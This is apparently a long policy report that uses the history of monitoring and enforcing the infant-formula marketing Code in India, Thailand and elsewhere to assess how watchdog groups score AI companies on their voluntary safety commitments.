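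The voluntary organisations did better at changing the law. A government task force that included them recommended amendments, according to the official reasons for the change on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. The National Commission for Women also suggested changes. From November 2003, the amended Act covered formula for children up to two, banned electronic advertising, and stopped companies from paying for health workers' conferences or research.

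In 2019 the Breastfeeding Promotion Network of India (BPNI), another of the four organisations, detected a breach of the ban on research funding that would ordinarily have been hard to see. It searched a public registry of clinical trials and found a Nestlé study of 75 premature babies in five hospitals, The Hindu reported. BPNI complained to the health minister on 17 July. India's medical research council then concluded that Nestlé's sponsorship broke the Act, according to Swissinfo's *Nestlé faces heat for sponsoring breastmilk substitute study in India*. BPNI did not need an informant in the hospitals because the information was already in the registry. A system card with enough detail could help an AI watchdog in the same way.

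Some complaints worked without going to court. BPNI warned the Delhi branch of the Indian Academy of Paediatrics about an event that Nestlé was holding for doctors. ThePrint's *Nestlé in trouble for 'influencing doctors to prescribe baby food' in India* reports that two paediatricians then declined to speak and the event was cancelled. Nestlé's nutrition institute told ThePrint that such workshops, which the Act allows, share science and do not promote formula. That could be a good defence in court, but it did not help Nestlé once the speakers had pulled out.

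Most complaints achieve less. *Monitoring and enforcement of Code-based legal measures to protect breastfeeding* (Ching, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) found that enforcement in India has rarely reached even the investigation stage. The Ministry of Women and Child Development oversees the Act but has no medical or food safety officers, so reports of breaches go back and forth between it and the health ministry. BPNI does most of the monitoring, and the other three organisations do little.

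*Letter to Shri Ajay Tirkey, Secretary MoWCD* (Dadhich, 2020), written by BPNI's national coordinator, is a routine complaint. It encloses a photograph of Nestlé's Nan Pro on sale at a discount in a New Delhi supermarket, cites the section that bans inducements, and asks the ministry to act. BPNI could have gone to court, but with limited staff and the ACASH case as a precedent, a letter must have seemed a better use of its resources. Counterview (2025) reported that BPNI sent a similar complaint to several government bodies in 2025 about a ready-to-feed formula from the Indian dairy company Amul.

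Officials do sometimes use the Act themselves. In the state of Haryana, they have confiscated products with illegal labels. A court summoned Nestlé India staff in 2014 after a complaint from a government health officer, according to Hindustan Times' *Nestle India summoned for violating IMS Act* (2014).

Despite these failures, companies seem to advertise formula much less openly in India than in many other countries. Ching and colleagues cite a 2016 survey that found no advertising on television, on social media or in newspapers and magazines, but did find breaches on labels and in shops, including online shops. Save the Children also concluded that India has far fewer breaches because its law is binding and officials enforce it. Other researchers found promotions on Indian social media around the same time, so the survey evidently missed some. Still, fear of prison and a watchdog that reads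 clinical trial registries may deter companies even if few cases reach a judge.

### Brazil, the Philippines and Bangladesh

Courts can be much faster than they were in the ACASH case. In 2022 a Brazilian consumer group, IDEC, sued Nestlé over growing-up milks in packaging that looked like its infant formula. According to a press release that Baby Milk Action reproduced, a São Paulo court ordered the company to put stickers on five products within 60 days, warning shoppers that the product was not infant formula and was unsuitable for children under two. IDEC's evidence was on sale in supermarkets, and anyone could check whether the products had the stickers.

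The Philippines has had a law on formula marketing since 1986, but the law was not enough on its own. *Breastfeeding Promotion, Support and Protection*, a review of six countries' programmes, found that exclusive breastfeeding (feeding a baby only breast milk) fell there when official promotion waned and the formula companies stepped up their marketing. It also reports that it took an intensive advocacy campaign to make the rules more effective. Monitors can supply such a campaign with evidence, but it also needs people who will spend months talking to legislators.

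In Bangladesh, the most visible improvement came through product registration, which no watchdog controls. Companies must register a formula before they can sell it, and officials used this requirement to remove idealising pictures and slogans, Ching and colleagues report. Some brands now come in plain packaging. The same officials have struggled to stop promotions in hospitals and online, where they have no comparable power over the companies.

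### How the World Health Assembly closed gaps in the Code

A breach report can also show that a rule is too narrow. IBFAN's volunteers regularly recorded conduct that the 1981 Code did not clearly forbid, and the Assembly later dealt with much of it in resolutions. Ching, Sethi and colleagues (2023), in *Law matters*, list the resolutions up to 2022. These are some of the main changes, together with the resolution of 2025:

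| Year | Gap or disputed practice | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Free or subsidised formula for maternity wards | Urged governments to have hospitals obtain formula through normal purchasing |
| 1994 | Free supplies elsewhere in health care | Extended the ban to the whole health care system |
| 1996 | Company money for health professionals | Warned against conflicts of interest and asked for monitoring free from commercial influence |
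| 2005 | Health claims for formula | Asked governments to stop them unless national law allowed them |
| 2016 | Follow-up and growing-up milks | Backed guidance that the Code covers them |
| 2025 | Influencers and personalised online adverts | Called for regulation and better monitoring of digital marketing |

The 2025 resolution has the best-documented link to the campaigners. IBFAN had already reported promotion through online shops in 1998, according to the table of earlier studies in Ching and colleagues' paper on enforcement. In 2020, the Assembly asked WHO to study digital marketing. It asked for guidance in 2022 and received it in 2023.

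IBFAN then lobbied for a resolution. IBFAN's *WHO Member States call for the regulation of Digital marketing* (2025) describes how Brazil and Mexico led a group of 21 countries that proposed it, and how IBFAN spoke for the proposal at WHO's Executive Board that February. Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *Monitoring Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (2025) reports that campaigners held an event on monitoring with UNICEF and Brazil's health ministry during the Assembly in May. The Assembly adopted the resolution a few days later. IBFAN's *After 3 year struggle, Resolution on Digital Marketing of baby foods adopted!* (2025) presents the adoption as a victory for the campaign.

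IBFAN clearly helped. So did WHO's own research on digital marketing and the governments that sponsored the resolution. But even if IBFAN deserves most of the credit, the resolution came 27 years after the group first recorded online promotion.

Health Policy Watch's *Assembly Acts Against Digital Marketing of Infant Formula* described the World Health Assembly as having "finally closed a loophole". That is true of the international standard, but governments still have to write the standard into national law. The Assembly's *Regulating the digital marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2025) states that "voluntary measures have proven ineffective or insufficient" for implementing the Code. The Assembly asks civil society to support new regulation, and WHO is to report on progress in 2028.

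IBFAN could take its evidence to governments, which didn't sell formula, but a watchdog that finds a gap in an AI company's safety framework has to persuade the company itself, which benefits from the gap.

### Do countries with stronger laws do better?

If monitoring leads to better laws, and better laws protect babies, monitoring should have some visible effect on marketing, feeding or deaths. *The effect of the implementation of the international code of marketing* (Constantino, Pichler and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to find one. It studied child deaths in Tanzania, where a Code law took effect in 1994, and Ghana, where one followed in 2000.

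Child deaths were falling in most countries anyway, so the researchers built a stand-in to compare each country with. To build Ghana's, for example, they took 20 African and Latin American countries that had no Code law and looked for the weighted mix whose death rate best matched Ghana's before 2000. If Ghana did better than the mix after 2000, the law might be the reason. To see how easily such a difference could arise by chance, they repeated the comparison for each of the 20 countries as if it had passed a law. If the country that did pass one shows the largest improvement of all 21, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

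Both countries came first for deaths from pneumonia and similar infections, with estimated reductions of 0.84 deaths per 1,000 births in Ghana, from a starting level of about 8, and 5.16 in Tanzania, from about 27. Tanzania also came first for diarrhoea, with an estimated reduction of about 8.2. The researchers found no effect on deaths from birth injuries or congenital conditions, which is reassuring because formula marketing shouldn't affect either.

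The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. With 21 countries, 4.8% is the lowest probability the method can produce, so each of these results only just passed the usual 5% threshold. Only the result for lung infections in Ghana passed a stricter test. For Tanzania, the researchers had only four years of cause-of-death data from before the law. They found no effect on total child deaths in either country, and none on diarrhoea deaths in Ghana, which had started to fall around 1995, possibly because of cleaner water.

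Breastfeeding rates raise a similar problem. Exclusive breastfeeding in Ghana rose from 2.2% in 1988 to 62.1% in 2008, according to figures that Constantino and colleagues cite. But the rise began twelve years before the law, and by 2023 the rate had fallen to 50% with the law still in force.

Data on formula sales weakly support the same conclusion as the data on deaths. *Implementation of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Ching, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 countries in East Asia and the Pacific, using WHO's score out of 100 for how fully each country's law reflected the Code in 2020. The Philippines scored 85 and consumed 9.0 kg of standard infant formula per child in 2019. Vietnam scored 73 and consumed 8.4 kg. Australia, which had no Code law at the time, consumed 53.7 kg.

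Across the 11 countries, the law score accounted for about 30% of the variation in consumption of standard formula. That was not statistically significant at the usual level, which would require about 36% with so few countries. Income could also explain the pattern, since Australians can afford far more formula than Filipinos. The score accounted for none of the variation in toddler milk consumption, as expected, because only the Philippines and Thailand had laws that covered milks up to age three.

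Companies may also move their marketing to products the law doesn't cover. In Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka, *Law matters* found that infant formula sold in smaller volumes than milks for older children, which national laws often cover less fully. A law can therefore work for the products it covers while parents keep buying similar ones labelled for older children.

Some countries don't fit the pattern at all. *Women's exposure to commercial milk formula marketing*, a WHO study of seven countries, found high exposure in Vietnam, despite its strong law, and the lowest in Morocco, which had no law. It suggests that a law may do little if the government doesn't pay for monitoring and enforcement. *The World Health Organization Code and exclusive breastfeeding* (Robinson, Buccini and colleagues, 2018) similarly concluded that the Code's effect in China, India and Vietnam depended on how seriously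 each country implemented it.

None of these studies measures the effect of watchdog groups. They compare laws, and a country can have a strong law because campaigners exposed breaches, because UNICEF helped to draft it or because its health minister cared about breastfeeding. Such a minister may also fund clinics and extend maternity leave, either of which could raise breastfeeding rates without any monitoring. Researchers also can't easily find countries without monitors for comparison, because IBFAN has groups in more than 100 countries. Counting breaches isn't a reliable way to measure the effect either, because extra volunteers can find more breaches even while they make companies behave better.

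A fairer test would be to randomly choose some districts for intensive monitoring in a country with a single national law, then survey mothers in every district with the same questionnaire. If fewer mothers in the monitored districts reported receiving free samples, the difference could reasonably be credited to the volunteers' monitoring.

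## Why did the breaches continue for four decades?

Nobody seems to have run such a trial. The volunteers may have prevented some breaches, but companies were still breaking the Code on a large scale forty years after the Assembly adopted it. WHO and UNICEF's *More than half of parents and pregnant women exposed to aggressive formula* (2022) describes a survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in cities in eight countries. Of these, 51% said that formula companies had targeted them with marketing, much of it in breach of the Code. Among women the share was 84% in the United Kingdom, 92% in Vietnam and 97% in China. More than a third of the women said a health worker had recommended a particular brand.

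World formula sales grew from about $1.5 billion in 1978 to $55.6 billion in 2019, according to *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* (Baker, Russ and colleagues, 2021). Inflation accounts for part of that growth, since American prices roughly quadrupled, but people also bought more formula. Between 2005 and 2019, the tonnage sold more than doubled, and sales per child under three rose from 3.5 kg to 7.4 kg.

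Sales don't measure how often companies broke the Code, though, because they can rise for other reasons. Incomes rose, more mothers took jobs away from home, and China's share of world sales went from 14% to 33%. Exclusive breastfeeding also rose, from 33% in 1995 to 42% in 2018. Both could rise because exclusive breastfeeding is measured only in the first six months, and companies sell a great deal of milk for older children. Still, the growth in sales kept increasing the reward for breaking the Code.

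### Countries with no law or no penalty

WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024), which they prepared with IBFAN, scores every country's law against the Code. By March 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 member states had some legal measure, ten more than in 2020. Most of these laws leave a lot out:

| What the country's legal measures do | Number of countries (of 194) |
|---|---|
| Include at least some of the Code | 146 |
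| Match the Code substantially (75 points or more out of 100) | 33 |
| Clearly cover milks for children up to age three | 38 |
| Name a body responsible for monitoring | 86 |
| Set out how to monitor | 24 |
| Define penalties | 93 |
| Set out how to impose the penalties | 27 |
| Require monitoring and enforcement to be independent, transparent and free of commercial influence | 17 |

A newer edition, WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), still identifies persistent gaps in the laws.

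The 48 countries without any legal measure include Malaysia, where IBFAN's documentation centre is based. WHO and UNICEF include countries that rely on voluntary agreements in this group. Another 53 countries have a measure that defines no penalty. That makes 101 countries, more than half the total, where a company could break the Code without risking a penalty under a Code law. The true number is probably lower, because European Union rules leave monitoring and penalties to each member state, and WHO and UNICEF had no information on what those states had done.

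Exclusive breastfeeding averages 53% in countries whose laws contain at least three of the five monitoring and enforcement provisions, and 27% in countries whose laws contain none. WHO and UNICEF take this as evidence that Code laws work if governments enforce them. But many of the countries with no such provisions are European, and European mothers may breastfeed less for reasons unrelated to how formula marketing laws are written.

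A country can also weaken a law it already has. Azerbaijan passed a fairly strong one in 2003, but in 2016 it removed the bans on pictures of children on formula packaging, on special displays and on sponsorship of events, including medical ones. A later amendment allowed manufacturers to advertise formula if they held a certificate showing that it was safe to eat, although safety was never the main objection to advertising it. The authorities have since recognised that the law needs another review.

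### Small fines and passive officials

Thailand's 2017 law does penalize illegal advertising, but the legislature cut the maximum fine from 300,000 baht in the draft to 100,000 baht, or about $3,000, in the final version. Suppose again that a billboard earns a company $50,000 and that one billboard in four leads to a fine. Even if the court always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is $750 per billboard. The legislature also cut the maximum prison term from three years to one, which may matter more to executives.

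WHO and UNICEF recommend penalties that reflect a company's size and rise with each repeat offence. They also suggest using product registration and operating licences, much as officials in Bangladesh did with labels. A multinational can easily pay a $3,000 fine, but it can't sell a product that the government refuses to register.

Officials often receive a report and do nothing, like the Indian ministries that passed BPNI's complaints back and forth. Even officials who want to act may be unable to. A health ministry may be able to ban formula adverts but have no power over the broadcasters and websites that carry them. Only 24 countries have written down how to look for breaches, so officials elsewhere may have no procedure to follow.

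Pakistan shows how long it can take to settle who is in charge of enforcement. The federal government issued an ordinance on formula marketing in 2002 but did not issue the rules clarifying it until 2009. In 2010 a constitutional amendment moved the subject to the provinces, which had to pass their own laws. Punjab did so in 2012, Sindh in 2013, Balochistan in 2014 and Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in 2015. For much of that time, a volunteer with a good photograph of an illegal advert would have struggled to find an official with clear authority to act on it.

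India's food regulator has recently become more active. In September 2026 it announced legal action against Nestlé India for breaching the rules on marketing infant nutrition, according to Claims Journal's *Nestle India Faces Legal Action Over Infant Formula Claims* (2026). Malik's *FSSAI issues notices over 'illegal' infant formula advertising* (2026) reports that a month later the regulator sent notices to Nestlé India, Abbott, Nutricia, Mead Johnson and a social media influencer over the promotion of formula on Instagram. India had banned electronic advertising of formula in 2003, almost 23 years before these notices. A notice is only the start of a case, and the last big case against Nestlé took more than nineteen years.

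### Toddler milks, influencers and private adverts

In 1984, when governments were starting to turn the Code into law, companies began marketing follow-up milks (for babies of 6 to 12 months) and toddler milks (for children of 1 to 3 years) much more intensively. Baker and colleagues report that in many countries these products now sell as well as infant formula or better.

Toddler milks are useful to a company even where few parents want them. Most big brands put the same name on every milk they make, so an advert for the toddler milk, with the same colours and logo, is very close to an advert for the infant formula. Campaigners call this cross-promotion. WHO rejected it in its 2016 guidance, but countries whose laws cover only milks for babies up to twelve months often can't do much about it.

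Online breaches are hard to stop partly because the person promoting the formula may not work for the company. WHO's *Scope and impact of digital marketing strategies for promoting breastmilk substitutes* (2022) found 434 influencers who promoted a formula brand or product in the first half of 2021, half of whom had more than a million followers. A branded influencer post reached about 163,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 for a manufacturer's post. Some influencers earn a commission when a follower buys with their discount code. If a regulator objects, the company might argue that the post is one mother's opinion and not an advert.

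One of the influencers lived in the United States, described herself as a Nestlé brand ambassador, and aimed her posts at Filipina mothers. She offered discount codes for shops in the Philippines that ship to the United States. The Philippines has one of the stronger Code laws, and researchers who inspected its shops found no promotions there, but customers might still have seen her posts on their phones. WHO (2022) warns that companies may get around national laws by marketing from abroad, and a Philippine health inspector probably could not fine an influencer in the United States.

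Only 37 of 194 countries explicitly banned online promotion when WHO checked. A general ban on advertising may cover the internet, but regulators can't enforce it against adverts they don't see. The tools WHO used could not detect "dark posts", the industry's name for adverts that only their targets can see.

Researchers can sometimes see members-only marketing by posing as customers. One joined a company's online baby club with an invented pregnancy and received three emails tailored to the week of pregnancy given at registration. This is an easy way to collect evidence of what a company sends to a typical member, but it can't show how many real women received the same messages.

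### Trade complaints and lobbying

Countries that export formula often question or object to strict laws that other governments try to pass. In *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*, Russ, Baker and colleagues (2021) searched World Trade Organization (WTO) records from 1995 to 2019 and found 245 interventions on formula, meaning questions, requests, complaints or expressions of concern about another country's rules. Most of the interventions aimed at existing WTO members came from the United States, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand, which export formula and milk powder.

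The total needs careful interpretation, because a polite question counts the same as an angry complaint. More than half of the interventions, 135, came while countries were applying to join the WTO, when existing members ask about almost everything. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine each had to answer 15 to 20 questions on formula. No exporter brought a formal dispute.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, sets international food standards, which WTO agreements use as a benchmark. A government whose rules go further than the Codex standard may have to justify them scientifically. Formula companies therefore have a strong interest in keeping that standard weak, and they have better access to Codex than to WHO. National delegations to Codex meetings can include company staff. At the 2019 meeting of the committee that drafts the formula standards, industry representatives made up more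 than 40% of the participants.

Russ and colleagues traced what happened when Thailand drafted its law:

1. In 2015, during a routine WTO review of Thailand's trade policy, the United States and New Zealand asked for the scientific rationale and suggested that the proposal departed from international standards.
2. In March 2016, American delegates raised the matter in the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade. They questioned the criminal penalties and the inclusion of follow-up milks.
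3. Australia, the European Union and New Zealand took up the same concerns that June, and Canada joined them later. Thailand faced 21 interventions in 20 months.
4. The final law had the smaller fines and shorter prison terms. It also let companies advertise milks for young children as long as the public would not take them for infant products.

The changes closely match the complaints, but the complaints may not have caused them. Companies could also lobby Thai legislators directly, and some legislators may have found the original penalties excessive. Still, the US Department of Agriculture reported that the changes might benefit American exporters. The exemption was valuable too, because companies in the Thai survey broke the Code most often with growing-up milks.

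Some governments have received open threats. Guatemala's 1983 law banned pictures of infants on labels, but the American company Gerber had a baby's face as its trademark. Baker and colleagues report that Gerber refused to remove it and that the US State Department threatened Guatemala's preferential trade status. In 1995 Guatemala's Supreme Court ruled that the law applied only to products made in the country, which exempted the foreign manufacturers whose marketing had inspired the Code.

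In 2018, American officials threatened Ecuador with trade measures and the loss of military support if it went ahead with a breastfeeding resolution at the World Health Assembly. At least ten other countries then declined to support the resolution. Russia took it up, and the Assembly adopted it.

Companies also challenge laws in court. In August 2023, five baby food companies argued that a new law in the Pakistani province of Sindh was unconstitutional. A court may agree with them, but a lawsuit also helps a company by discouraging other provinces from passing similar laws while the case is open.

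Pressure of this kind doesn't always succeed. In Sierra Leone, according to WHO and UNICEF, industry groups lobbied parliamentary committees against a bill, offered money to trade unions and civil society groups to oppose it, and pressed the president's office not to sign it. Parliament still passed the bill in July 2021, and the president signed it. Its supporters had also lobbied, spending the previous year winning over ministers, health workers, religious leaders and journalists.

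### Monitoring for a month at a time

A company advertises all year. Most monitoring lasts for a few weeks or months and then stops until somebody finds more money.

The difference in scale is largest online. WHO followed 264 social media accounts belonging to formula manufacturers and counted 77,200 posts in six months, or almost 13,000 a month. About four in five were comments or replies. One Indonesian account published 251 adverts but wrote 29,800 comments, which can increase a post's reach because platforms show posts with a lot of discussion to more people. IBFAN's members, searching in 31 countries in their spare time, recorded 266 promotions in one month. The two counts come from different years and measured different things, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

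WHO could count so many posts because it used a commercial service that companies normally use to track their own brands. The survey of 8,500 parents was also expensive. A research division of the advertising group M&C Saatchi carried it out with support from the Gates Foundation, and campaigners can't rely on a foundation to pay for such research every year.

WHO and UNICEF want governments to write a source of funding into the law so that monitoring does not depend on each year's budget. Governments that already inspect food, tobacco or medicines could have the same inspectors check compliance with the formula rules at a modest extra cost.

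### What the companies say

The companies dispute much of this, beginning with what counts as a breach. They argue that the Code covers substitutes for breast milk, and that a drink for a two-year-old isn't one. In 2016 the Assembly "welcomed with appreciation" WHO's guidance on these products instead of adopting it, and Nestlé concluded that governments had no obligation to apply it.

The companies' argument is a serious one. At Codex, the European Union, Canada, Brazil and Ghana all took the position that milks for children aged one to three are not made as breast-milk substitutes, Russ and colleagues report. Brazil and Ghana can't fairly be called careless about breastfeeding, since both have laws that closely follow the Code. But WHO recommends breastfeeding to two years or beyond, so a milk for an eighteen-month-old can easily replace breast milk. The argument is stronger for a child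 of two and a half, whose mother has probably stopped breastfeeding, though it doesn't excuse selling toddler milk in a tin that looks like the infant formula.

Anyone who thinks the Code stops applying at twelve months of age will count far fewer breaches than IBFAN does, even if they accept all of IBFAN's photographs.

Companies also argue that they should answer to national law, as Nestlé's nutrition institute did when it pointed out that Indian law allows its workshops for doctors. The Code partly supports this argument, because governments are supposed to apply it "as appropriate to their social and legislative framework", so a legislature may reasonably adopt only part of it. It is also hard for a company to plan its marketing around a campaign group's view of the spirit of the Code. But Article 11 separately makes manufacturers responsible for their own conduct, whatever the government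 does. If national law were the only standard, companies would have no responsibilities under the Code in 48 countries. The industry also lobbies to keep those national laws weak, which makes its argument seem less principled.

The third defence is that parents need information. In 2012 a trade association for Abbott, Danone, FrieslandCampina, Mead Johnson and Nestlé told legislators in Hong Kong that strict rules would violate "the fundamental right of consumers to information and choices". It also said there was no scientific evidence that promoting foods for children over six months had affected breastfeeding.

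Parents who use formula do need to know how to prepare it safely and what is in it. The Code meets this need by requiring instructions on labels and allowing companies to give health workers scientific and factual information. But much of what companies tell parents is not this kind of information. WHO and UNICEF found marketing that encouraged mothers to believe that formula keeps babies full for longer, or that breast milk gets worse with time. The companies have a better case on price, because a ban on coupons and discounts also applies to mothers who have already decided to use formula and want to pay less for it.

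UNICEF has compiled 36 common industry arguments, with replies, in a guide for campaigners and officials. IBFAN's *Breastfeeding Advocacy Toolkit* calls the arguments misleading and without legal merit. That is too dismissive in the dispute over toddler milks, because governments with good laws disagree about it.

Industry groups would narrow the Code, in the Hong Kong case to products for the first six months. WHO's researchers found that it doesn't adequately cover online marketing, because it doesn't specifically address the use of personal data to find pregnant women or define the responsibilities of influencers and platforms. They called for "transnational frameworks" as well as stronger national laws, since one country can't easily police adverts from another. The Assembly could in theory go further and replace the Code, which is a recommendation, with a binding treaty like the one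 it adopted for tobacco in 2003. That would be a risk for campaigners, because the governments that fought Thailand's law would help write the treaty, and it might well be weaker than the Code.

### The condition that failed most often

The condition for a watchdog that failed most often, out of the five, was a penalty larger than the profit from a breach. Most of the 93 countries that define a penalty have not set out how to impose it, and Thailand's maximum would be negligible to a multinational. Nearly as often, campaigners had nobody with power over the company to appeal to, because many governments had no law, had one but named nobody to enforce it, or gave way to exporters.

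The Code's rules were usually clear for infant formula but much less clear for toddler milks. Detecting breaches was seldom the main obstacle to enforcement while companies advertised on billboards and in shops, but it is becoming one as they move to private messages. The volunteers' records were the most reliable part of the system. Companies argued with IBFAN for decades about what its photographs meant, and the practices in them mostly went unpunished anyway.

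## How well do AI companies score on their promises overall?

AI companies do most of their safety work out of sight, so the groups that check their promises rely mainly on what the companies publish, whereas IBFAN's volunteers can photograph a billboard or pick up a tin of formula. Several of the groups that check AI companies produce scorecards that reduce a company's conduct to a percentage or a letter grade.

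A low score can mean that a company broke a promise, that it published too little for anyone to tell, or that its safety work is poor. Most scorecards mix at least two of these.

### Turning the White House promises into scores

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

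The commitments don't specify how much a company has to do. The researchers therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. The seventh commitment, for example, includes "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The researchers turned that phrase into a score as follows:

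1. They made it one of four indicators for the seventh commitment, alongside safety research, privacy and protecting children.
2. They set a test. The company had to identify such a team publicly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
3. They searched the company's publications for evidence, by hand and with an AI search tool.
4. Two researchers scored the company separately, each citing a source. If they disagreed, the whole group discussed the case and settled the score.

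Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had included trust and safety checks in their model launch process and had authorised their teams to block malicious users. Anthropic scored 0 because the researchers found statements about the importance of safety but no evidence that it had empowered a trust and safety team. It would have received the same score if it had such a team but had never written about it.

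The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. That figure overstates their consistency, because two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

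The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. Eleven scored 0, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, apparently because Palantir has full marks in the table but 0 in the text.) These low scores are worrying because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

But the companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Wang and colleagues warn that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements quiet. Giving such a company a zero is like IBFAN giving a zero to every hospital that wouldn't let its volunteers in. Some disclosure seems possible, though, since at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators.

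The scoring method can also overstate a company's performance. Companies that make no audio or images automatically received full marks for watermarking them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and without them it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

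The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies do. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would do that anyway to sell their products. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part of it. That would make it easier to separate new safety measures from old ones.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

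The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. That month, the Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

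The tracker's grades reflect both whether a company has a framework and how good it is, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean the company missed the deadline. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

The grades of February 2025 are also out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published new or revised frameworks since. The missing documents are a more lasting finding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, name six signatories that had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. (IBM and Samsung also signed, but they appear neither on that list nor among the twelve companies that METR credits with a framework.)

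Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. This is about the closest AI equivalent so far to a billboard advertising infant formula, because anyone can see that the document is missing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades companies much more broadly. The fourth edition of its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using published documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight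 to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
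| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Some of the changes since December are smaller than the letter grades make them look. The institute seems to round down, so OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 it needed for another C+, although the report's text gives it a C+ in one place. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

The test also changed between December and July. The July edition added indicators on military use and serious safety incidents, both in the area of current harms, where xAI received an F. A new expert had joined the panel, and xAI had stopped answering the survey. The fall from D to F isn't enough to show that xAI became less safe, though it may well have.

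Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. Every company did poorly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+. This area covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

These grades are a fairly weak measure of whether companies kept their promises. A company could keep all its promises and still get a D, because only one of the 37 indicators directly measures adherence to the Seoul commitments. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, though none of the Seoul or White House commitments required it to. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey.

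The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. It also left out the protection of model weights, because companies disclose so little about it. Wang and colleagues found almost no information on it either, but they scored it anyway and gave most companies a zero. Failing to disclose these protections therefore lowered a company's score on Wang and colleagues' scorecard but had no effect on the Institute's.

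AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also rated companies' safety work overall. According to the institute, he last updated the site in September 2025.

### Ratings of documents and disclosure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the text of the companies' safety frameworks. It lists its ratings as updated in July 2026. The 2025 version, described by Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than "we may consider".

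Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. These scores measure a young industry against the standards of nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural. But they also calculated that a framework combining the best provision any company had written for each criterion would score 51%, so most companies could do far better just by copying their competitors.

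All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and seven scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Both criteria matter a good deal to watchdog groups.

SaferAI's percentages measure how strong the promises are, not whether companies keep them. A careful company that wrote little would score below one that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, but it is still awkward for a group that grades companies.

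Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to measure only disclosure, so a company can score well by publishing unflattering information. Its 100 indicators include the data and computing power behind a model and how people use it. The institute lists editions from October 2023 and May 2024, and Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the index, describe it as annual.

### Where the scorecards agree

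The most widely rated companies come out like this:

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

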